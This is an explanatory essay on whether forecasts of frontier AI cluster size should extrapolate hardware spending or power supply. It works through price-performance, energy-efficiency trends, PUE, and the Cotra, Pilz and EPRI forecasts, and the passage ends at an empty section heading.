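# Dollars or watts: which limit should drive forecasts of AI compute

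## Compute per dollar and compute per watt

Companies train and run frontier AI models, the most capable of their day, on clusters of specialized chips in data centers. Much recent progress in AI came with larger clusters, so AI forecasters want to know how large clusters will get. They can extrapolate either how much companies spend on hardware or how much power companies can get to run it.

In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) project the size of the largest cluster in 2030 by extending the trends in hardware spending and power. They start from Colossus, the largest cluster they knew of in March 2025, which is in Memphis and belongs to Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI). It had 200,000 chips, about $7 billion of hardware and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts (MW). If both trends continue, the largest cluster in June 2030 will have $200 billion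 of hardware and need 9 gigawatts (GW), as much as nine nuclear reactors generate. Between 2019 and 2025, it hardly mattered which trend a forecaster used, because the cost of the leading clusters grew 1.9 times a year and their power 2.0 times. The choice matters if only one trend slows, and Pilz and colleagues expect $200 billion to be easier to secure than 9 GW in one place.

### What the units measure

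A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is one arithmetic operation on numbers with a fractional part, such as multiplying 1.5 by 2.25. FLOP/s is the number of these a machine can do per second. Nvidia's H100, the main chip in Colossus, does about 10^15 FLOP/s when each number takes up 16 bits and about twice that at 8 bits, so a speed means little without its number format. Chip counts also mislead because newer chips are faster. For example, the projected 2030 cluster has 2 million chips but the speed of 20 million H100s. Analysts therefore often count in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI, a research organization that estimates the size of data centers from satellite images, permits and company statements, defines one H100-equivalent in its *Methodology* as 1.979×10^15 FLOP/s at 8 bits.

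Training compute is the total FLOP used to train a model. It equals the cluster's peak speed times its utilization (the share of that speed it reaches in practice) times the duration of training. xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5×10^26 FLOP on some 100,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*. At 40% utilization, which Pilz and colleagues assume for training runs, this would take 146 days in 16-bit arithmetic or 73 days in 8-bit arithmetic.

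Price-performance is FLOP/s per dollar of hardware. Colossus had a theoretical peak of 2×10^20 FLOP/s (at 16 bits) and its hardware cost $7 billion, which gives about 2.9×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar, or $35 per trillion FLOP/s. Energy efficiency is FLOP/s per watt. Dividing the same peak speed by the site's maximum power of 300 MW gives about 6.7×10^11 FLOP/s per watt. A watt is one joule per second, so this is also the number of FLOP per joule, and each FLOP took about 1.5 trillionths of a joule. Efficiency in practice is the speed a cluster actually reaches divided by its average power draw.

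Capital cost covers the chips, servers, networking, buildings and land a company must buy or build. Epoch AI estimates it at $38 billion per GW of IT power, of which $26 billion goes to servers and networking and $12 billion to construction. Total cost of ownership is a yearly figure that adds electricity, maintenance, staff and taxes to annualized capital cost. To annualize a purchase, analysts multiply its price by a factor that depends on its lifetime and the cost of capital. Epoch AI uses 0.24 for servers in its model of a typical US site with 1 GW of IT power, so $1 million of servers counts as $240,000 a year. The whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year.

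IT power is the power for the computing equipment alone, while facility power also includes cooling and conversion losses. The 99 AI data centers that Epoch AI tracked at the end of November 2026 had 15.7 GW of IT power and 20.4 GW of facility power. Facility power divided by IT power is the power usage effectiveness (PUE), which is 1.3 for these sites. A PUE of 1.0 would mean no overhead. The chips use well under half of facility power. For Nvidia's GB200 systems, Epoch AI puts facility power at 2.44 times chip power, multiplying by 1.53 for the servers, 1.14 for switches and other IT equipment, and 1.4 for the facility.

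PUE is usually a ratio of energy used over a year, and Google's averaged 1.09 in 2025. A developer sizing a grid connection needs the ratio of capacities instead, which has to allow for the hottest days. Epoch AI's default for this peak PUE is 1.2 for companies like Google and Amazon and 1.4 for everyone else.

Dollars per watt, the capital cost of a cluster divided by its power, depends heavily on which power is used. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) gives $44 billion per GW of server power, which is the same price as $38 billion per GW of IT power. Dividing $44 billion by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment gives $38.6 billion, and dividing again by a PUE of 1.3 gives about $30 billion per GW of facility power. The Colossus figure of $7 billion for 300 MW, or $23 per watt, is lower partly because it leaves out the building.

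Watts measure the rate of energy use, and watt-hours measure the total amount used. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year, which is an average of 1 GW over 8,760 hours. Grid connections, transformers and turbines are limited in watts, but customers pay for electricity mostly by the watt-hour. A site can therefore be short of power even if the energy would cost its owner relatively little.

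Mixing capacity with average use is another easy mistake. Our World in Data shows an estimate by the International Energy Agency of about 485 terawatt-hours for all the world's data centers in 2025, an average of 55 GW. AI data centers reached about 30 GW in the last quarter of that year, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. It does not follow that AI took more than half of the electricity. The 30 GW is what the sites could draw at the end of the year, and AI data centers typically average 60–80% of their capacity. (This is not the utilization in the formula for training compute. A chip that reaches 40% of its top speed can still draw most of its rated power.)

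### Run, site and fleet

Forecasts of AI power in 2030 range from 4 GW to 100 GW, and much of the spread comes from forecasting different things. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, prepared with Epoch AI, forecasts 4 to 16 GW for a single training run, according to S&P Global. Pilz and colleagues' 9 GW forecast is for a single site. For all AI capacity in the US, the EPRI paper forecasts more than 50 GW, according to the American Public Power Association. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, projects 100 GW for US AI data centers by extending the recent trend to the end of the decade.

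A site is usually bigger than the training run it hosts. Pilz and colleagues found that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company-owned clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest training runs needed. Owners divide sites among users and workloads. Grok 4 used a larger share than most, the equivalent of half the chips in Colossus. A run could also be too big for any single site, since Google DeepMind and OpenAI have reportedly spread some runs over several. Definitions of a site also vary. Pilz and colleagues require one contiguous campus, while Epoch AI groups buildings that share an owner or operator and are less than about 10 km apart, even if no network connects them.

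Fleets are far larger still. Colossus 2, the largest known site in late November 2026, had about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, and chipmakers had sold 20.2 million by the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's count. Most of a fleet is used to answer users' requests and run experiments, not for final training runs. At the three AI companies for which Ostrovsky gives figures (OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai), final training made up less than a quarter of spending on research and development compute.

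The distinction matters when comparing money with power, because a budget covers a whole company while a grid connection serves a single site. A company can have enough power across all its sites and still lack 9 GW at any one of them. Comparing its whole budget with the power at its biggest campus would make power look scarcer than it is.

Around 2023, people usually described a cluster by its chips. The one that trained GPT-4, for example, had about 25,000 Nvidia A100s. Early in 2025, OpenAI announced its Stargate data center program as a $500 billion investment. That September, it announced a partnership with Nvidia for "at least 10 gigawatts" (OpenAI, 2025). It gave the number of chips only as "millions of GPUs", and Nvidia was to provide its money in stages, gigawatt by gigawatt. These figures are plans, and The Information reports that the gigawatts are coming online much more slowly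 than announced.

Gigawatts also leave out how much computing each watt provides. These are Epoch AI's estimates for the three sites with the most IT power in late November 2026:

| Site | IT power (MW) | H100-equivalents | H100-equivalents per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1,246 | 1,475,000 | 1,184 |
| New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 1,037 | 818,000 | 789 |
| Abilene (Oracle, for OpenAI) | 824 | 1,019,000 | 1,237 |

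Abilene has a fifth less power than New Carlisle, where Amazon uses its own chips, but a quarter more compute. The ranking by megawatts is somewhat uncertain. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) gives its accuracy as within a factor of 1.4 about 80% of the time.

### Two identities

Write C for the compute capacity of a cluster in FLOP/s, M for the money its hardware cost, p for price-performance, P for its power and e for its energy efficiency. Then

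C = M × p (compute capacity = money × FLOP/s per dollar)

C = P × e (compute capacity = power × FLOP/s per watt)

M is the purchase price of all the hardware in the cluster, not a year's budget. For Colossus, $7 billion at 2.9×10^10 FLOP/s per dollar and 300 MW at 6.7×10^11 FLOP/s per watt both come to 2×10^20 FLOP/s. For the projected cluster of 2030, $200 billion at 10^11 FLOP/s per dollar and 9 GW at 2.2×10^12 FLOP/s per watt both come to 2×10^22 FLOP/s.

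For an existing cluster, both equations hold by definition, because p is C divided by M and e is C divided by P. Researchers can therefore use them to fill gaps in the data. Epoch AI infers the compute of most sites from their power and the efficiency of the chips their owners probably use, then estimates capital cost by multiplying the same power by a fixed price per watt. Pilz and colleagues often work from chip counts, and when they find no published figures for cost or power, they estimate them from the number and type of chips. A cost trend and a power trend from one dataset can be largely the same measurement in two units, so their agreement is weak evidence for either forecast.

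The two identities can give different forecasts, depending on which input the forecaster extrapolates. A forecaster who extrapolates spending (M) calculates that the cluster will need 9 GW and assumes that much power will be available. One who extrapolates power (P) calculates the spending required and assumes the money will be available. If the best site available in 2030 offers only 4.5 GW, then at the same energy efficiency the power calculation gives 10^22 FLOP/s, while the spending calculation still gives 2×10^22 FLOP/s.

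Dividing one identity by the other brings the disagreement into the open:

M / P = e / p

The left side is dollars of hardware per watt of facility power. It is about $22 in the 2030 projection, close to the $23 for Colossus. Putting $200 billion of hardware on a 4.5 GW site would mean spending $44 per watt, and reaching 2×10^22 FLOP/s there would require chips twice as efficient as the trend implies. Anyone who keeps the spending forecast must assume either such chips or a second site.

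A constraint is binding if loosening it would raise the amount of compute built, while loosening the others would not. At Epoch AI's price of $38 billion per GW of IT power, a developer with $38 billion can pay for 1 GW. If the local utility can supply only 600 MW, another billion dollars adds no compute but another 100 MW adds a sixth to the cluster, so power is the binding constraint. If the developer has $19 billion and the utility can supply the full gigawatt, money is. The 600 MW case assumes that the developer cannot use any of the remaining $15.2 billion to get more power. If on-site gas turbines could supply the missing 400 MW soon enough, the limit would again be mostly money.

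## Forecasting compute from spending

To forecast compute from spending, forecasters multiply a budget by the share that goes to one cluster or training run, and then by the computation a dollar buys. They project later years using growth rates for the budget and for price-performance. For example, OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025. Its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion in 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

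Because OpenAI mostly rents its compute, the price that matters is FLOP per dollar of rent. In October 2025 a one-year contract for an H100 cost $1.70 an hour, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. At 10^15 FLOP/s and 40% utilization, the chip does 1.44×10^18 FLOP in an hour, or 8.5×10^17 FLOP per dollar. A forecast for OpenAI's largest training run in 2026 could then go like this:

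1. The starting budget is $16 billion in 2025.
2. Assume that 10% of it goes to the largest run, which makes $1.6 billion.
3. At 8.5×10^17 FLOP per dollar, this buys 1.4×10^27 FLOP.
4. The budget grows 3.1 times, so the run gets $5 billion in 2026.
5. Price-performance grows 1.3 times, to 1.1×10^18 FLOP per dollar.
6. The 2026 run gets 5.5×10^27 FLOP, four times as much as in 2025.

Step 5 proved wrong almost immediately. By March 2026 the same H100 contract cost $2.35 an hour, and at that price $5 billion buys only 3.1×10^27 FLOP.

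The 10% in step 2 is a guess, and there is little evidence on it. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) estimates that developing a model takes 1.2 to 4 times the compute of its final training run, so the final run would be 25–83% of the total. At OpenAI, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final run's share was under a quarter, though their totals also include research that never led to a released model. None of these totals includes the compute used to answer users' requests.

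A forecaster who starts from the whole industry's spending also needs to estimate an AI company's share of the world's compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI's compute had been growing about fourfold a year while the world's tripled, so its share grew by about a third each year. This can't continue for long. If OpenAI and Anthropic together have 20% now and their combined share keeps growing at that rate, it will reach about 80% within five years.

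### Cotra's forecast

Ajeya Cotra of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy used this method in her 2020 report on biological anchors. She wanted to know when developers could afford to train AI powerful enough to transform the economy. She used biological quantities, such as the processing power of the human brain, to guess how much computation this would take, and projected how much the largest training run could use in each year.

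Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* sets out Cotra's assumptions. Cotra expected the largest run of 2025 to cost $1 billion. For later years, she worked backward from what a company could raise. Big technology companies held $50–100 billion in cash and had market values about ten times as large, and she thought one might borrow 10–50% of its market value for a sufficiently promising project. If the whole project cost 2 to 10 times as much as the final run, a company could spend about $100 billion on that run by 2040. Spending would therefore double roughly every two years from 2025, and eventually level off at 1% of the largest economy's GDP. She also expected compute prices to halve every 2.5 years, but considered this forecast among the least certain in her report.

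Cotra's original model projected a $1 billion training run in 2025 at 4×10^17 FLOP per dollar, or 4×10^26 FLOP in total. That is close to the 5×10^26 FLOP that xAI used for Grok 4, but two errors had canceled out. In 2022 Cotra noted that newer chips gave 2–3 times as many FLOP per dollar as the chip she had used, that big companies paid a half to a third of the rental price, and that utilization had risen from a third to about half. Together these corrections raised her 2025 figure about ninefold, to 3.8×10^18 FLOP per dollar, at which a $1 billion run would have had nearly eight times the compute of Grok 4. At October 2025 rental prices for H100s, Grok 4's computation would have cost about $590 million in 16-bit arithmetic or $300 million in 8-bit. So her original budget was too high by a factor of about 2 to 3, and her original FLOP per dollar was too low by a factor of 2 to 4.

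Those are small errors for a five-year forecast. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, also rates Cotra's forecasts of spending and price as close. Her big error was on algorithmic progress, which she assumed would be about 30% a year and the retrospective puts at 200%. That error greatly affects estimates of when transformative AI will arrive, but not of how many FLOP a budget buys.

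Her growth rate for the years after 2025 looks less accurate so far. She assumed a doubling every two years, or about 1.4 times a year, but Epoch AI reports that the largest cloud companies' capital spending is growing about 1.7 times a year, and OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026.

Other forecasters did worse in a 2022 Forecasting Research Institute tournament, which asked similar questions of 169 participants, 80 of them superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records). The superforecasters' median forecast was that the largest training run by the end of 2024 would cost $35 million, and that this cost would double only every 8.4 years. Less than five months after the tournament closed, OpenAI released GPT-4, which Cottier and colleagues estimate cost $40 million to train. Many participants had just applied a modest multiplier to current costs. In one team, five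 of eight forecasters used faulty price data, much of it from an outdated Wikipedia article, and so predicted future prices worse than chips had already achieved (Hadshar quotes the team's complaint about this).

### What training runs and clusters have cost

Cottier and colleagues estimated the cost of training 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten most compute-intensive when it came out. They multiplied the price of the chips by 1.64 to include the rest of the server and by 1.23 to include the network between servers, then counted the value this hardware lost during each training run as a cost of that run. They assumed that hardware loses 28% of its value per year because newer chips make older ones less valuable. Hardware that cost $10,000 is thus worth $7,200 a year later, and using it for the next 90 days costs about $570. They then added the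 cost of electricity.

Measured this way, the cost of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of 2.4 a year since 2016, with a 90% confidence interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grow at almost the same rate, a factor of 2.5 a year, but are about twice as high.

The $40 million for GPT-4 is an amortized cost, which covers only the small part of the hardware's useful life that the training run used up. Buying the hardware cost about $800 million. The amortized figure is right for judging whether a model earned back its cost, but a forecaster estimating how large a cluster someone can afford needs the purchase price. Using $40 million would give a cluster one-twentieth of the real size. Published "development costs" also need care, since staff pay made up 29–49% of the total for the four models Cottier and colleagues studied in most detail.

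Pilz and colleagues fitted trends to the 57 clusters that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up, between January 2019 and the beginning of March 2025. Hardware cost grew by a factor of 1.9 a year (90% interval 1.8 to 2.1) and 16-bit performance by a factor of 2.5 (2.4 to 2.7). The cost of a run grows faster than the cost of a cluster partly because runs have been getting longer. Pilz and colleagues also attribute the gap to staff costs, but Cottier and colleagues' growth factor of 2.4 a year for the cost of a run covers only hardware and electricity.

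Dividing 2.5 by 1.9 gives the gain in FLOP/s per dollar, about 1.3 times a year. The reliability of this figure depends on the cost estimates, which Pilz and colleagues expect to be within a factor of 3 of the truth in 90% of cases. Each estimate multiplies the number of chips by the chip price, the same 1.64 and 1.23, and 0.85 for an assumed bulk discount of 15%. The $7 billion estimate for Colossus is $35,000 per chip, which implies a price of about $20,400 for the chip alone. Using Epoch AI's 2024 price of $28,000 for an H100, the formula would put Colossus at $9.6 billion.

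If every estimate were too low by the same factor, the growth rate would still be right, but it would be wrong if the error changed over time. For example, if true costs had risen by half relative to the estimates over the six years, hardware cost would have grown by a factor of 2.03 a year instead of 1.9, and price-performance by 1.23 instead of 1.32. Some change in the error is plausible because governments owned many of the early systems, companies own most of the later ones, and they get different discounts.

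### How fast price-performance improves

Older estimates for individual chips have performance per dollar growing by a factor of close to 1.3 a year. Epoch AI found that 16-bit FLOP/s per dollar doubled every 2.3 years (35% a year), and every 2.95 years (26% a year) for top chips. *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year* (Rahman, 2024) gives the round number that many forecasters use.

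The newest estimate, from Epoch AI, is higher, with price-performance growing 49% a year from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money buyers spent on them, excluding servers and networks. The period includes most of the switch to Blackwell, the Nvidia generation after the H100's. That switch explains much of the growth, since price-performance grew only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Blackwell chips.

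These jumps can make a short-term forecast wrong even if the spending forecast is perfect. Epoch AI's quarterly figures add up to $120 billion of chips in 2024 and $196 billion in 2025, an increase of 63%. A forecaster who predicted this exactly and assumed the usual 30% gain in computing power per dollar would have expected 2.1 times as much computing power to be sold in 2025 as in 2024. The chips bought in 2025 provided 91% more computing power per dollar, so the total sold was 3.1 times as much. The previous year's gain was 23%, so the same rule would have given a slightly high forecast.

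Over longer periods the jumps average out, but the choice of trend still matters. Over five years, price-performance grows by a factor of 3.7 at 30% a year and 7.3 at 49% a year.

### Why prices make an unstable denominator

Much of a chip's price is profit for the seller. Cottier and colleagues estimate that manufacturing an H100 costs about $5,300, excluding research and development, while Epoch AI puts its 2023 price at $30,000. If Nvidia had halved that price, it would still have charged almost three times the manufacturing cost, and FLOP/s per dollar would have doubled without any technical progress.

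Google and Amazon design chips for their own use and pay their manufacturing partners much smaller margins than Nvidia charges. By Epoch AI's figures, Google gets 2.5 times as much performance per dollar from its TPU v6e as Nvidia's customers get from the GB300, a top Blackwell chip. An outside buyer would get less performance per dollar from the TPU than Google does. If companies move spending from Nvidia to their own chips, average price-performance jumps once, and a forecaster who mistakes the jump for a trend will be too optimistic. The gap between manufacturing cost and market price also affects older data. For Google's TPU v4, Cottier and colleagues estimated $2,200 from manufacturing costs and $12,100 from the prices of comparable chips, and settled on about $5,200.

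Discounts are mostly secret. Pilz and colleagues cite analysts who imply that Microsoft paid a third less than other buyers, and a report that Oak Ridge National Laboratory got nearly half off the chips for its Summit supercomputer.

Number formats are a larger source of confusion. AI developers moved from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the late 2010s and have been moving to 8-bit. Pilz and colleagues count only 16-bit performance, so they miss the doubling in speed from the latest move. Spread over six years, that doubling would add 12% a year and raise their implied annual growth factor from 1.32 to 1.48. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses 32-bit performance, which is a poor guide to how developers now train models. Epoch AI's newest series multiplies operations by their bit width, so an 8-bit operation counts half as much as a 16-bit one. Each of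 these measures is reasonable, but combining a starting level from one with a growth rate from another can distort a forecast if the two count different things. It is unclear how much further developers can lower precision.

Inflation matters less. Epoch AI's 49% figure is in constant dollars and would be 45% in nominal dollars. Multiplying a nominal budget by the constant-dollar trend overstates compute by about 3% a year, or 15% after five years.

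The gap between renting and owning is much wider. Spreading Colossus's cost of $35,000 per chip over the chip's life, using Epoch AI's factor of 0.24 a year for servers, gives about $0.96 an hour, excluding the building and electricity. The cheapest one-year contracts of late 2025 cost $1.70 an hour. Rental prices also vary. For mid-October 2026, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives a median advertised rate of $3.53, well above the transaction price in its headline. Amazon's on-demand rate was $6.88, according to the consultancy IntuitionLabs. Depending on which of these three rates a forecaster uses, a $1 billion budget buys between 145 million and 365 million H100-hours.

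### Are hardware prices falling?

It depends on what the price is for. The trends of Pilz and colleagues for leading clusters give three different answers. In their data the number of chips per cluster grew 1.6 times a year and power 2.0 times, so dividing the growth in hardware cost by each gives:

| Hardware cost | Calculation | Change per year, 2019 to early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Per chip | 1.9 / 1.6 | up 19% |
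| Per FLOP/s | 1.9 / 2.5 | down 24% |
| Per watt of facility power | 1.9 / 2.0 | down 5% |

Chips have become more expensive because each generation is bigger and faster. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much in 2025 dollars as its P100 did in 2016, and delivers about 200 times the performance. A given chip model usually gets cheaper with age. The H100, for example, fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. Prices show no clear sign of falling further in 2026. The cloud company Spheron found H100s listed at $25,000 to $35,000 in July. SemiAnalysis reports that early in the year, as memory prices soared, server makers raised the prices of AI servers by more than their own costs had risen. Akash Network, another cloud company, cites news reports of 15–17% price increases on Nvidia's Blackwell and next-generation Vera Rubin systems for early 2027.

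Buyers who switch to new chips still get more FLOP/s per dollar. At 2025 prices, a GB300 gives 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100, and a 16% price increase would only reduce that to 2.0. But H100 contract prices rose 38% between October 2025 and March 2026, so renters who stayed with that chip faced a 38% higher price per FLOP/s. Newer chips have also become more expensive to rent. Akash Network gives a median of $6.22 an hour for Nvidia's B200 in August, and EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives $9.52 for late November, though the two use different measures and the true rise may be smaller.

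The 5% fall in cost per watt is too small to distinguish from no change, since the 90% interval for power growth alone runs from 1.6 to 2.2. Summit cost about $15 per watt in 2019 and Colossus $23 in 2025, which seems to suggest a rise, but Oak Ridge's discount on Summit's chips could explain much of the difference. Epoch AI's current figure of $26 billion for servers and networking per GW of IT power comes to $20 per watt of facility power, not far from Colossus. Chip data also suggest that cost per watt has stayed roughly constant. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, found computation per watt improving about as fast as computation per dollar, and dollars per watt don't change when both improve at the same rate.

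Energy's share of the cost depends on the chip's price per watt rather than its price per FLOP/s. If a new chip does twice as much computation for the same price and power, the price per FLOP/s and the electricity per FLOP both halve, so the split between hardware and electricity costs stays the same.

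## Forecasting compute from electric power

In the best-known model linking AI's electric power to its compute, published in a 2025 white paper, EPRI and Epoch AI assumed that training runs would keep growing at about their recent pace and calculated how much power the largest run would need. A forecaster who thinks power is the limit has to use the same equation in reverse, calculating how large a run the available power allows.

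### From compute to power

A cluster's power times the duration of a training run is the energy the run uses, and energy times FLOP per joule is training compute. So, from one year to the next,

growth in power = growth in training compute / (growth in run duration × growth in energy efficiency)

In EPRI's example, training compute quadruples each year, while runs get 26% longer and hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient. Because next year's run lasts 1.26 times as long, its cluster only has to be 3.17 times as fast to do four times as much computation. Each watt does 1.4 times as much, so the cluster needs 2.27 times as much power.

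The power demand of the largest AI training runs has grown by a factor of about 2.2 a year since 2018. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW, and xAI used about 150 MW to train Grok 3, which it released in February 2025.

For its forecast to 2030, EPRI kept the growth of compute at 4.2 times a year but changed the other two inputs:

| Yearly growth factor | Recent trend | Low-power case | High-power case |
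|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 4.2 | 4.2 | 4.2 |
| Energy efficiency | 1.26 to 1.40 | 1.52 | 1.33 |
| Run duration | 1.26 to 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.10 |
| Power | 2.2 | 2.3 | 2.9 |

The 33% figure for efficiency is the average of two estimates of the chip trend, 26% and 40%. The 52% figure also includes a doubling from a switch to 8-bit arithmetic, spread over five years.

EPRI's forecast is higher than the historical trend mainly because it assumes slower growth in the duration of training runs, which means that clusters must grow faster to deliver the same compute. Many recent frontier runs lasted about 100 days. If duration grew 26% a year, runs would last 400 days after six years, close to the limit of 14 to 15 months that Jaime Sevilla and colleagues calculated in 2022. They found that a longer run would be outperformed by one that started later, with better chips and algorithms, and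 finished on the same day. Competition gives developers reason to keep runs well below that limit. EPRI therefore assumed that duration would grow 10–20% a year (15% would mean 200-day runs by 2030).

EPRI then drew all three growth rates at random from their ranges, using 3.6 to 4.9 times a year for compute, and calculated the growth in power for each draw. The median was 2.6 times a year, and 80% of the results fell between 2.2 and 2.9. EPRI's trend line is at about 80 MW at the beginning of 2025. Five years of growth from there gives 4.1 GW at 2.2 times a year and 16.4 GW at 2.9 times a year, which matches the published range of 4 to 16 GW for one training run in 2030. Starting from Grok 3's 150 MW instead would give 8 to 31 GW.

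At the median growth rate, the largest run would need 9.5 GW at the start of 2030, slightly more than the 9 GW Pilz and colleagues project for the largest single site in June 2030. In the past, the largest company-owned clusters were about ten times as fast as the largest runs required. Both forecasts can hold only if a single run uses all of the world's largest site or is spread across several sites. Google DeepMind trained its Gemini 1.5 models in more than one metropolitan area, and Google has reportedly linked data centers 15 to 50 miles apart. But communication delays reduce training efficiency more as the distance grows, and the developer still has to pay for all the chips.

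### From power to compute

Rearranging the equation gives

growth in training compute = growth in power × growth in energy efficiency × growth in run duration

The algebra is the same, but the assumption about cause and effect is different. In EPRI's version, developers decide how much compute they want and then get the power for it. The paper doesn't model limits on supply, and says it is unclear whether 10 GW training runs will be feasible by 2030. In the rearranged version, developers train the largest model that the available power allows.

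Suppose the power available for the largest run grows only 1.5 times a year. If efficiency improves 33% a year and runs get 15% longer each year, training compute grows 1.5 × 1.33 × 1.15 = 2.3 times a year. After five years it has grown about 63-fold, compared with about 1,300-fold at EPRI's rate of 4.2 times a year.

The direction of the calculation also determines how better chips change the forecast. If the chips of 2030 are twice as efficient as expected, the median run in EPRI's model needs 4.8 GW instead of 9.5 GW, and its compute stays the same. In a model that starts from a fixed 4 GW, the compute doubles. Both forecasters accept the same data on chips, so that data can't settle which model is right. The choice between dollars and watts matters because they disagree about whether power is scarce.

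EPRI acknowledges that a breakthrough in efficiency could speed up growth in compute instead of slowing growth in power demand, especially if a shortage of power limits training. It adds that companies' plans for very large data centers are some evidence against such a shortage. That evidence is weak, since the plans only show that companies expected to get the power.

EPRI has a better argument for starting with compute. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2018, despite large changes in the AI industry and in how developers build models. A larger run also needs a larger model, more data and preliminary experiments at scale, so developers might not be able to use a sudden jump in chip efficiency right away. But power hardly limited training in those years. Even the 150 MW that xAI used in Memphis was only 5% of the local utility's peak demand. The same growth rate may not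 hold when runs need several gigawatts.

Doubling chip efficiency doubles compute at a power-limited site only if the owner can afford to fill the site with the new chips. If those chips do twice as much per watt but no more per dollar, a full site has twice the compute and costs twice as much to equip. Lower-precision arithmetic, by contrast, raises both FLOP/s per watt and FLOP/s per dollar. A developer that moves from 16-bit to 8-bit training can get up to twice the FLOP from a cluster it already owns, without more power or money. EPRI's low-power case treats this as a saving of electricity, though the paper notes that developers could train larger models instead. They probably will, since a company that has paid for a cluster has little reason to leave half of it idle.

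A forecaster also can't simply copy EPRI's figures for duration, because the 10–20% figures are based on the assumption that a developer in a hurry can build a bigger cluster. A developer that can't get more power has a stronger reason to wait, since a 200-day run gives twice the compute of a 100-day run on the same cluster. Longer runs could therefore make up for some of a power shortage, but going from 100 days to the 14-month ceiling multiplies compute by only about four, and that gain can't be repeated.

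### From a gigawatt to a training run

Forecasters need a starting level of compute to apply growth rates to, and if they estimate it from a site's power, they have to subtract the power that never reaches the AI chips. Epoch AI's factors for Nvidia's GB200 systems imply that a site needs 2.44 watts at peak load for every watt of chip power, so the chips account for 41% of facility power.

The peak PUE of 1.4 is the least certain of these factors. It is the average of two sources' figures, 1.44 and 1.35, and some chillers are twice as efficient as others. At the PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes for Google and Amazon, the same grid connection can support 17% more chips.

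The ratio was similar for the previous generation. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, but a server with eight of them draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, or 1,275 watts per chip. Large clusters need about 1,500 watts per chip, as Colossus did with 150 MW for its first 100,000 chips. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 2.5 to estimate AI power capacity worldwide.

A forecast for a run that uses a whole 1 GW site could then go like this:

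1. The site has 1 GW of facility power.
2. Dividing by 2.44 leaves 410 MW for the chips.
3. Nvidia's B200 has a power rating of 1,000 watts, so the site can run 410,000 of them.
4. Each is 2.27 times as fast as an H100, which makes 930,000 H100-equivalents, or 9.3×10^20 FLOP/s at 16 bits.
5. At 40% utilization, 100 days of training comes to 3.2×10^27 FLOP.
6. If power then doubles in a year, efficiency improves 33% and runs get 15% longer, next year's run gets 3.1 times as much, or 9.8×10^27 FLOP.

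Step 4 gives about 1,300 H100-equivalents per MW of IT power, close to Epoch AI's 1,237 for the Abilene site. The result in step 5 is also about what $5 billion would have bought at March 2026 rental prices for H100s. Skipping step 2 and assigning the whole gigawatt to the chips would overstate the compute by a factor of 2.4.

Other chips give different results. With the Amazon chips at New Carlisle, the same gigawatt would provide about 40% less compute than these steps give.

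### How fast energy efficiency improves

Estimates of how fast chips' energy efficiency improves range from 26% to 40% a year. A 2023 study by Marius Hobbhahn and colleagues found 26%, with an interval of 23% to 29%, across 47 chips used for machine learning between 2010 and 2023. Epoch AI's data on nine widely used AI chips give 40%, with an interval of 30% to 60%. EPRI notes that the larger sample gives a more reliable number but may be less representative of the chips that leading developers buy. Epoch AI still gives roughly 40% in its overview of AI energy use.

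Recent chips show different rates of improvement in energy efficiency. The B200 does 127% more FLOP/s than the H100 and draws 43% more power, so it does about 60% more computation per watt. EPRI puts that at 27% a year over the two years between the chips. Google's TPU v6e was 67% more efficient than the TPU v5e and came out only 13 months later. Nvidia has advertised a 25-fold improvement for the B200, but only for particular tasks that use already trained models. Peak speed is the better comparison for large training runs, which developers optimize heavily.

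A power forecast depends on the efficiency of whole clusters, including overhead. Pilz and colleagues found that this efficiency improved by a factor of 1.34 a year. Dividing their estimate of performance growth by their estimate of power growth (2.5 / 2.0) gives only 1.25, but the power trend is uncertain enough to be consistent with either figure.

Over five years, efficiency grows by a factor of 3.2 at 26% a year and 5.4 at 40% a year. For a fixed amount of power, a forecast that uses the higher rate therefore predicts 69% more compute.

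Number formats can distort these comparisons just as they distort price-performance. In theory, switching from 16-bit to 8-bit training doubles FLOP per joule, but the gain in practice may be smaller if lower precision makes training less effective or chips harder to keep busy. A forecaster who applies the 52% growth rate to a starting level already in 8-bit FLOP/s, as Epoch AI's H100-equivalents are, would also count the doubling twice, because both the rate and the starting level include it.

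### How long efficiency can keep improving

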